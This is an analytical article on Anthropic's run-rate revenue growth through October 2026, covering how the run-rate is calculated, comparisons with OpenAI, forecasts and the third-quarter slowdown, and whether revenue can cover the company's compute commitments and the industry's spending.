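# Anthropic's revenue growth as evidence in arguments about AI revenue and compute spending

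## What Anthropic's run-rate measures and how fast it has grown

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that sells access to Claude, a family of AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it, and the two companies are now close rivals. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which use Claude for coding and other professional work. Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was below $100 million at the start of 2024 and about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, a few weeks before the company first sold shares to the public.

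Anthropic's revenue shows what customers will pay for advanced AI more directly than most other numbers do. The large technology companies sell AI alongside many other products, and Amazon, which supplies computing capacity to Anthropic and owns part of it, does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic. Investors therefore treat sales at Anthropic and OpenAI, which specialize in AI, as evidence about the whole industry. AI stocks fell in October 2026 on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was far lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). They fell again on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI's sales had stalled. CoreWeave, which rents out data-centre capacity, was down 12% that day and the chipmaker Nvidia was down 8%, though a Senate hearing of Nvidia's chief executive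 had also hurt Nvidia's shares (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

Anthropic's growth comes up in three disputes. Forecasters disagree about whether it can last. Investors and critics disagree about whether AI companies will earn enough to pay for the compute (chips and data-centre capacity) the industry is building. People also disagree about whether the growth is a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most mental work, is near. All of these arguments rely on the run-rate, so it matters how Anthropic calculates it.

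### The formula and its cautions

Some of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, and others pay a flat monthly subscription. The company annualizes the two streams separately and adds them:

run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription fees)

Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported this formula in May 2026, citing an unnamed source, and the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the passage. Anthropic later gave the same method in its share-sale documents (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, nearly a year. A 28-day window also contains exactly four of each weekday, so quiet weekends affect every reading equally.

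Suppose a company collects $400 million in usage fees over 28 days and $50 million in monthly subscriptions. Its run-rate is 13 × $400 million + 12 × $50 million, or $5.8 billion. If usage fees rise by $40 million in the next 28 days, the run-rate rises by $520 million, to $6.32 billion. A fall of $40 million would lower it by the same $520 million, and customers who pay by usage can cut their spending without cancelling anything.

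Anthropic warns that its run-rate is neither a forecast nor a substitute for revenue under GAAP, the US accounting rules. It also warns that holidays can push the figure up or down, and that the figure can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. The company expects the run-rate's growth to slow, possibly sharply. Nobody outside the company has verified the internal data behind the calculation, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) also noted. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy.

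### The record since 2024

No single document gives the whole series. The investment firm InterCapital puts the run-rate at roughly $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* adds $4 billion for July 2025. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which reconstructs the company's finances from public statements, Anthropic announced $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May, each time alongside a funding round. The April figure of $30 billion comes from The Next Web. The July 2026 figure comes from documents that Bloomberg saw and that Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* summarised. The 30 September figure is the least certain of the 2026 points because it is Ehsan's own calculation. The most recent figure, $81 billion for 31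 October, comes from Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November.

OpenAI is still a private company, and most of its numbers reach the public through leaks and statements to investors. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in mid-2024 that annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion, up from $1.6 billion in late 2023. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar later wrote in a blog post that annualized revenue was $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. For 2026, The Next Web put OpenAI at $25 billion in the spring, *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) traces the figures for August and September, and Forlini gives the November figure.

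| Date | Anthropic run-rate ($bn) | OpenAI annualized revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | – | 1.6 |
| January 2024 | about 0.09 | – |
| Mid-2024 | – | 3.4 |
| End of 2024 | 1 | 6 |
| July 2025 | 4 | – |
| End of 2025 | 9 | over 20 |
| February 2026 | 14 | – |
| April 2026 | 30 | 25 |
| Late May 2026 | 47 | – |
| End of July 2026 | over 65 | – |
| Mid-August 2026 | – | over 40 |
| 30 September 2026 | about 71 | nearly 50 |
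| 31 October 2026 | about 81 | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | about 50 |

Anthropic's run-rate grew about elevenfold in 2024, ninefold in 2025, and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. Growth slowed during 2026, from more than fivefold between the end of December and late May to about 1.7-fold in the next five months.

InterCapital repeats a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Amodei was probably quoting an annualized growth rate. The table shows growth from $9 billion to $30 billion in that quarter, a little more than a tripling, and a company that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year. An annualized rate based on three months is not directly comparable to the yearly factors of nine and eleven, which measure growth over a full twelve months.

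### Run-rate against reported revenue

Reported revenue is what a company has recognised for a past period under accounting rules. When sales are rising, it is always lower than the run-rate because the period includes earlier months with lower sales. If a company sells $100 million in January, $200 million in February and $400 million in March, it reports $700 million for the quarter, which comes to $2.8 billion a year. Multiplying March's sales by 12 gives a run-rate of $4.8 billion. Both annual figures are correct, and they differ only because sales grew during the quarter.

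If sales grow smoothly by a factor g over a year, the run-rate at the end of the year is g × ln(g) ÷ (g − 1) times the year's revenue, where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio is about 1.4 for a company that doubles in a year and nearly 2.6 for one that grows tenfold. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to its prospectus, as reported by Reuters and relayed by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The run-rate at the end of that year was about twice as large, so writing that Anthropic "made $9 billion in 2025" overstates the year's sales by a factor of two. The ratio is lower than smooth ninefold growth would give because the growth came early, with the run-rate quadrupling by July and then slightly more than doubling over the rest of the year.

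Reported revenue can also be used to check the run-rates, which no outsider has verified. If they are accurate, each quarter's revenue multiplied by four should fall within the range of run-rates that Anthropic gave around that quarter. The first-quarter figure below comes from documents that Fortune (2026) described. The later two come from the amended filing, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covered.

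| Quarter of 2026 | Reported revenue ($bn) | Times four ($bn) | Run-rates around the quarter ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 19 | 9 at the start, 14 in February, 30 in April |
| April–June | 11.6 | 46 | 30 in April, 47 in late May |
| July–September | 17.0 | 68 | over 65 at the end of July, about 71 on 30 September |

Revenue in all three quarters was consistent with the reported run-rates. If a run-rate had been inflated by, say, a third, revenue would have fallen well short of the pace it implied. The October figure can't be checked this way until fourth-quarter results come out. If sales stay at their end-of-October pace through December, Anthropic should report a little under $20 billion for the quarter. A much lower number would mean that October was an unusually good month or that sales fell afterwards.

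### Gross and net reporting

Sales through cloud providers cause much of the difficulty in comparing the two companies' revenue. A business can buy Claude directly from Anthropic, or through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Under gross reporting, the AI company records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense. Under net reporting, it records only $80 of revenue. The company is left with $80 either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under the gross method.

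Anthropic reports revenue gross, while OpenAI reports it net for certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. An AI company reports gross if it is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, and net if it is only an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

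This difference contributed to conflicting reports of OpenAI's revenue. On 29 September 2026 Mills reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, having grown more than 70% since the start of July. On 8 October the *Financial Times* put it at about $50 billion. Mills (2026) then explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's on the same basis.

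Dina collected conflicting accounts of where the $70 billion figure came from. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information's source traced it to a single investor, who estimated it after Friar said that the run-rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

$70 billion is 40% more than $50 billion, which is a large gap to attribute to partners' shares alone. The investor may have reached the higher estimate by adding 70% to the $40 billion that the press had reported for mid-August. That gives $68 billion, but it counts the growth of July and early August twice. The August figure was itself too high because it included revenue from Microsoft's cloud customers that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the $50 billion figure. Sacra, a research firm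 that tracks private companies, puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. Growth of 70% from there gives roughly $46 billion, or somewhat more if sales were already rising during that quarter.

A day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November, OpenAI was still at about $50 billion, roughly 20% below its internal expectations.

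The accounting choice matters less for Anthropic. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6 to 10%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* puts payments to cloud partners at roughly a tenth of projected revenue, which supports the upper end of that range. The adjustment would lower Anthropic's October run-rate to between $73 billion and $76 billion, still about one and a half times OpenAI's. It matters more for April, when Anthropic took the lead with $30 billion to OpenAI's $25 billion. Net reporting would lower Anthropic's April figure to $27 billion or $28 billion, close enough to OpenAI's that other differences in method could have reversed the order.

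Such differences may well exist. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run-rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes a method that combines active subscriptions with a projection of usage over the coming year. This resembles Anthropic's method, but outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figure without knowing the exact window and multipliers. It is therefore safe to say that Anthropic now sells considerably more than OpenAI, but not to give an exact ratio.

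Arguments from Anthropic's growth rate hardly depend on whether revenue is counted before or after cloud partners take their share of sales. If that share is constant, gross and net revenue grow by the same factor. Even if it had risen from zero to a tenth of revenue in a year when gross revenue grew tenfold, net revenue would still have grown ninefold.

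## Whether the growth will last

Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated when Anthropic's annualized revenue would overtake OpenAI's. Epoch assumed that past growth would continue without slowing, so revenue in the months that followed is a test of how well past growth predicts future growth in this business.

### Forecasts from the start of 2026

Epoch collected revenue figures from company statements and press reports, starting when each company first reported $1 billion a year. It then fitted an exponential curve to each series, which assumes that revenue multiplies by the same factor every year. The best fit was growth of 10× a year for Anthropic (90% interval: 8× to 12×) and 3.4× a year for OpenAI (3.3× to 3.6×). Both curves fit the data closely.

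If Anthropic's revenue grows 10-fold a year and OpenAI's grows 3.4-fold, Anthropic will catch up in ln(r) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) years, where r is the ratio of OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's at the start. OpenAI's revenue was about twice Anthropic's at the start of 2026, which gives 0.64 years, or August. This matches Epoch's estimate of August 2026, at about $43 billion each, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

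These intervals cover only the scatter of the data around the curves, not the chance that the growth rate itself changes. Epoch warned that growth this fast often slows as markets fill up and competitors cut prices. Both companies expected slower growth. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2.2× growth in 2026, and Anthropic was projecting 4× or less.

Epoch found weak signs that Anthropic's growth had already slowed. When it allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit put the change in July 2025, with growth of 7× a year afterwards. A statistical comparison favoured this fit over one with a constant growth rate by 7 to 1, and on that trend the crossover moved to December 2026.

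Anthropic's run-rate overtook OpenAI's in April, four months before Epoch's central estimate but within its interval. On 6 April, according to Willison, Anthropic announced that its run-rate had passed $30 billion. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion at the end of February, according to The Information. Differences in accounting could mean that the true crossover came some weeks later, but hardly after May, when Anthropic reached $47 billion. Nearly all of Epoch's error came from underestimating Anthropic's growth. Growth of 3.4× a year from $20 billion would have put OpenAI at about $28 billion in early April, not far from its actual figure. Growth of 10× a year from $9 billion would have put Anthropic at about $16 billion, roughly half its actual figure.

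Anthropic's own projections were further off. The Information reported that the company had set a conservative goal of $28 billion for the end of 2026 and in mid-December 2025 had projected $32 billion. It passed the goal by early April and the projection by May. The Next Web reported that Anthropic then told investors its run-rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. The run-rate reached more than $65 billion. Amodei's prediction about Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's was more accurate. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later cited, he called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year.

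VentureBeat reported that Amodei told a developer conference in May that Anthropic had tried to plan for "a world of 10x growth per year" but had grown at an annualized rate of 80× in the first quarter. He said this was why the company was short of compute. The 10× figure is hard to reconcile with the December projection, since $32 billion is only about 3.6 times $9 billion. Amodei may have meant the plan for buying compute, or an optimistic scenario. Either way, Anthropic expected far less growth than it got, even though it had the best view of its own sales.

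### The case for continued growth

In an August follow-up for Epoch, *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) combined Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, because some of Anthropic's growth had come from catching up with OpenAI. The total roughly tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. You and Bye had expected growth to slow as the two companies got larger, but it sped up.

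The August total of $105 billion is probably somewhat too high, because it includes OpenAI's overstated figure for that month. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion for the end of October to OpenAI's roughly $50 billion gives about $131 billion, a quarter more than in August and more than four times the total at the start of the year. Over the two and a half to three months from August to the end of October, the two companies' combined revenue grew at a pace that would make it two to three times as large in a year, slower than in either 2024 or 2025.

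People who expect more growth also argue that revenue is better evidence than share prices or investment. Investors can be wrong about the future for years, whereas a business that uses Claude every day can judge whether it is worth the price. On this view, anyone who predicts a sharp slowdown after a long record of rising purchases bears the burden of proof.

Sceptics reply that a trend doesn't explain what causes it. Any company that kept growing faster than the economy would eventually become larger than the economy. At 10× a year from $81 billion, Anthropic's run-rate would reach $81 trillion in October 2029, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. Tenfold annual growth therefore has to end within about three years unless the world economy becomes many times larger. A similar calculation by You and Bye shows that AI revenue growing 3× a year would match the size of the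 world economy in about six years. They call this arithmetic "very naive" and say it is not a forecast. Such calculations limit how long the growth can last, but it could slow at any point before then.

Customers' daily use of the product makes a collapse in sales less likely, because most of them are paying for something they have tried. But they can be right about its value and still have no reason to buy ten times as much next year.

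### Why growth might level off

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up as the product spreads and leveling off once most potential buyers have it. A company that keeps growing for a long time usually does so through a series of S-curves, with each new product driving growth as the last one matures.

You and Bye suggest that 2026 could be one such curve. Coding agents, AI programs that write and change software with little supervision, became good enough for much professional work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Customers who had been waiting for that then bought quickly. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern with ChatGPT, rising from about $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion a year in 2023, before growth slowed to 3× in 2024.

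Whether the growth lasts depends on whether it comes from progress in the models or from diffusion, the spread of existing abilities to new users. Growth from diffusion runs out after a few years. But if each improvement in the models opens up a new group of uses, revenue can keep climbing for as long as the models improve. You and Bye suggest large software projects and office work outside coding as possible next uses. Spending on office work is still far behind spending on coding, judging by figures from Anthropic's prospectus. According to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), business users who did not use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, averaged under $75 a month, while the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users spent roughly 20 times as much.

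Comparisons with other companies are of limited help because so few have grown this fast. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*, published in April, compares Anthropic with earlier record-holders. Google took three years, from 2002 to 2005, to grow from about $400 million to $6 billion. Snowflake, a data company, took a decade to reach $1 billion. Zoom roughly quadrupled its revenue when the Covid pandemic moved meetings online.

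Zoom and Moderna, which both boomed during the pandemic, are the usual examples of how such growth ends. Zoom's growth fell to single digits within two years. Moderna, a vaccine maker, went from less than $1 billion of revenue in 2020 to more than $18 billion in 2021, a steeper rise than Anthropic's from $1 billion in 2025, but was below $7 billion by 2023. The Moderna comparison is the weaker one, because the pandemic created demand for its vaccine and the end of the pandemic removed it, while no outside emergency is driving sales of Claude. The Zoom comparison is stronger, because Zoom kept most of its new revenue and only stopped growing quickly. Anthropic's growth could slow in the same way, since a company that has moved its programmers to coding agents will probably keep paying for them but won't add to growth by making that move again.

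### The third-quarter slowdown

The first hard evidence of a slowdown came in October, when the press reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Henry Blodget (2026) noticed in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that quarterly revenue had grown by $5.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second.

Blodget then estimated monthly sales within the quarter. A run-rate of $65 billion in July means sales of about $5.4 billion that month. Subtracting this from the quarter's $16.8 billion leaves $11.4 billion for August and September, or an average of $5.7 billion a month. Sales therefore grew by only a little over 3% a month after July. The filed figure of $17.0 billion raises this to a little over 4%, which matches the run-rate's rise from $65 billion to about $71 billion over the same two months. Between late May and the end of July, the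 run-rate had grown by around 15% a month.

Blodget offered several explanations: August is a slow month, Anthropic may have lacked the capacity to serve more customers, demand for AI may have been weakening, or customers may have been switching to cheaper Chinese models. Later data allow a rough check on most of these.

Summer holidays explain a little of the slowdown. SaaStr calculated that Anthropic would have needed another $1.44 billion in the third quarter, about 8% of that quarter's revenue, to add as much as it had in the second. The dip around Christmas reduces a quarter's revenue by about 3%, so the August dip would have had to be about two and a half times as large to explain the whole shortfall.

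Price cuts explain a little more of the slowdown. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported from the filing. If customers would have bought just as much at the old prices, third-quarter growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. Growth in the previous quarter was 144%, so most of the slowdown must have had other causes.

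Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to American businesses, tracks its customers' AI spending per employee. The top 1% of these customers matter most to demand, because they account for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, according to Fortune (2026). SaaStr calculated that a firm in this group with 100 employees spends as much on AI as about 600 typical firms of the same size. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the economist Ara Kharazian reported that the top 1% had cut their AI spending per employee by 9.7% in August.

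Kharazian allowed for summer holidays but put more weight on falling prices. Companies pay for AI by the token, a small unit of text, and the average price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, so a customer had to use about 70% more tokens to spend the same amount. Businesses were also moving routine work to cheaper models from the same providers. The most capable models' share of token use fell from 53% in August to 45% in September. Kharazian did not think Chinese models were the cause, because only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used open-source models.

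The Ramp figures are too unstable to support much of the argument. Ramp first put July spending by the top 1% at about $7,400 per employee and soon raised it to $7,976. By early November SaaStr was quoting $9,873. These revisions are larger than the August dip. Ramp's customers also include unusually many start-ups and technology firms.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed competition. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, some objected to how long the company retained data from its top model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. OpenAI's revenue fits this explanation. If its run-rate really grew by 70% in the third quarter, demand for AI was strong and much of it went to OpenAI. Limited capacity may have contributed too. Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term compute during the quarter, which suggests that it had more demand than its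 long-term contracts could meet.

### October and the choice of window

Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Ehsan's figures for October supported this, with Anthropic's run-rate rising about 14%, from roughly $71 billion to $81 billion. Blodget had prematurely taken Anthropic's silence about September's run-rate as a sign that growth was over for now. OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn, so customers may have been moving back to Anthropic.

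*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending by Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October but was only 1.65% higher than in September. Spending by the top 1% rose by nearly 7%, to $10,199 per employee, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026). Anthropic could have grown faster than either of these rates by winning business from rivals or by selling more to large companies and foreign customers outside Ramp's sample. The 28-day window behind the run-rate may also have covered an unusually good month.

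Ehsan notes that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September, about as fast as revenue. About 250 of them paid at least $10 million, according to EconoTimes. These counts combine new customers with existing ones who now spend more, so they don't show how much of the growth came from each.

Estimates of Anthropic's current growth rate depend heavily on which months are compared. The yearly growth factor is the final run-rate divided by the first, raised to the power 12 ÷ m, where m is the number of months between them. The run-rate rose ninefold in the ten months from the end of December to the end of October, which gives a yearly factor of 9 to the power 1.2, or about 14.

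| Window in 2026 | Run-rate ($bn) | Rise | Annualized growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January to late May | 9 to 47 | 5.2× | about 50× |
| Start of January to end of October | 9 to 81 | 9× | 14× |
| August and September | 65 to 71 | 9% | 1.7× |
| August to October | 65 to 81 | 25% | 2.4× |
| October alone | 71 to 81 | 14% | 4.9× |

All five factors come from the same series, so someone arguing for explosive growth and someone arguing for a plateau can both quote a correct number. Small errors in the run-rate also change the factors for short windows more. If September's run-rate was $70 billion or $72 billion, October's factor would be 5.8× or 4.1×, respectively. A $1 billion error in the October figure would barely change the ten-month factor.

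A better check is to compare the run-rate with steady 10× annual growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025, which would reach $61 billion at the end of October and $90 billion at the end of December. Anthropic's $81 billion was about a third above the October figure. But in late May its run-rate was twice what steady growth would have produced, and the lead has been shrinking since. Growing 10× in a year requires about 21% a month, and Anthropic grew more slowly than that even in October, when growth rebounded.

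Anthropic would finish 2026 at about $88 billion if it kept growing at the pace of August and September, and at about $105 billion at October's pace. Growth for the year would be close to tenfold in both cases, although most of it happened before August. In April The Information considered how Anthropic might reach $100 billion by the end of the year, which would now require growth of about 11% a month.

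In dollars, the growth since spring looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Anthropic added about $11 billion to its run-rate in the month before 6 April and $10 billion in October, when the run-rate was more than twice as large. From 6 April to the end of October, it added about $7.5 billion a month on average. If it kept adding that much, the run-rate would be about $96 billion at the end of 2026 and $186 billion a year later, or 1.9 times as much.

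## Whether AI revenue can pay for the compute, or the spending is a bubble

Arguments about an AI bubble often merge two questions: whether Anthropic can pay for the compute it has ordered, and whether total customer spending on AI can repay what the technology industry is spending on chips and data centres. Anthropic could pay its bills even if its suppliers build too much, or run out of money even if the industry does well overall.

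### Anthropic's profits and losses

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The second quarter was its only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The figures below come from Nolan and from Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. Adjusted profit leaves out charitable donations and pay in shares.

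| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($bn) | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses ($bn) | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating result ($bn) | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating profit ($bn) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

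The compute matters more for the future. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when it needed more than it had booked, it paid a premium. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*), so about half went on short-term contracts. If long-term contracts had supplied the same capacity for, say, a third less, Anthropic would have saved nearly $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. The company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct.

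The third-quarter net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor holds notes worth $1 billion and the company's valuation triples. The shares the investor can claim are then worth $3 billion, so the company records a $3 billion debt and a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. The investor records a matching gain. Amazon put $8 billion into such notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

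The charges reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert to shares. But the charges don't reduce the cash available for compute, and they end when the notes convert. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already.

### What the commitments require

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, most of it for compute and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic already spends.

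Anthropic's commitments of $451.6 billion average about $106 billion a year over the four and a quarter years from October 2026 to December 2030. Its run-rate revenue is $81 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the company would take in about $344 billion over the period, which would not cover the commitments even if it had no other costs.

It does have other costs, so revenue has to exceed the compute bill. Dividing third-quarter revenue by 吕's figure for compute spending gives $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute. This agrees with the $1.70 that the *Financial Times* reported in October, according to 虎嗅网's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026). At $1.70, commitments of $106 billion a year call for revenue of about $181 billion, a little over twice the October run-rate. The required revenue is lower at first and higher later:

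| Period | Commitments per year ($bn) | Revenue needed at $1.70 per dollar ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 71 | 120 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 117 | 199 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 30 | 51 |

Anthropic could reach these levels without another year of tenfold growth. Since April, its run-rate has grown by an average of about $7.5 billion a month. At that pace, it would take in about $118 billion in the first period, almost exactly what it needs, and its run-rate would pass $199 billion in early 2028.

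This calculation leaves out several things. Some of the commitments may never fall due. 吕 reports that about $214 billion of them carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as suppliers finding finance and finishing their sites. But *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver. Anthropic will also sign new contracts. Deutscher put its purchase commitments, which exclude leases, at about $314 billion in the third quarter, nearly six times the $55 billion reported nine months earlier.

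Anthropic could also have broken even in the third quarter with less than $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute. Its costs other than compute were about $4.6 billion on the adjusted measure, so about $1.46 would have been enough on that measure. Using $1.46 lowers the $181 billion to about $155 billion.

Anthropic also has large reserves, which Nolan put at $146.6 billion at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and available credit. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, Anthropic could afford about $48 billion of compute a year at $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, and its reserves would cover the rest of its commitments until about the middle of 2029. The November share sale gives it longer. Anthropic planned to sell more than $80 billion of shares, including a separate placement of $26 billion. So if revenue stalled completely, Anthropic would still have several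 years to renegotiate contracts or find other buyers for the capacity, though probably on poor terms, because the stall would also reduce demand for compute.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, modelled a milder scenario. MarketWatch reported that he would cut his valuation of Anthropic from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if spending on AI resources passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. Commitments so far are well below $600 billion.

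### Amodei's argument for buying less compute

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute, given how soon he expected very powerful AI. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic had to decide early in 2026 how much capacity it wanted at the end of 2027. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion after one more year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

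To be ready for that, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five-year contracts. If revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The shortfall would be much larger if revenue grew 5× a year, which would produce $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

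Amodei therefore bought enough compute for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for the full tenfold growth, accepting that Anthropic might have to turn some demand away. He also accused unnamed rivals of spending without understanding the risk. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) also reported this remark. Patel objected that if AI were about to match a country of geniuses, even $5 trillion would be a good price for the compute. Amodei said he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He thought it could take one or two years, or at a stretch five.

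So far, 2026 has supported both sides of Amodei's trade-off. The first step of his example has nearly come true, because Anthropic is on course to end the year with a run-rate of $88 billion to $105 billion. If it had ordered enough capacity for that revenue in advance, it could have avoided much of the costly short-term compute. But the second step now looks very unlikely. If Anthropic keeps growing at its average pace since April, a compute bill of $1 trillion a year would be more than five times its run-rate at the end of 2027.

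Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of profit, in which an AI company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, for a profit of $50 billion before other costs. If customers need only $30 billion of the compute, revenue falls to $90 billion but compute spending stays the same. The company then loses $10 billion but has more compute for research. In this model, whether the company makes a profit or a loss depends on whether it underestimated or overestimated demand.

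The third quarter doesn't fit this model. Anthropic underestimated its need for compute and still made an operating loss, because it bought more at a premium. In the model, the company can't do this and has to take compute from research.

### Industry spending and the money from customers

The sums are larger across the industry. In February, Ma reported planned capital expenditure for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Google's parent Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta. By October, according to Fortune, the plans had risen to about $220 billion at Amazon, $205 billion at Alphabet and $145 billion at Meta, and Microsoft planned about $170 billion. Together, the four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion, more than five times the roughly $131 billion combined revenue run-rate of Anthropic and OpenAI.

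This comparison makes the gap look too large, because data centres and chips last for years. If the equipment lasted five years on average, $740 billion of capital expenditure would cost $148 billion a year before interest and electricity. Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, which gives a similar total of $100 billion to $225 billion a year. At $1.70 of revenue for each dollar of compute, AI companies would need about $250 billion of revenue a year to support $148 billion of compute.

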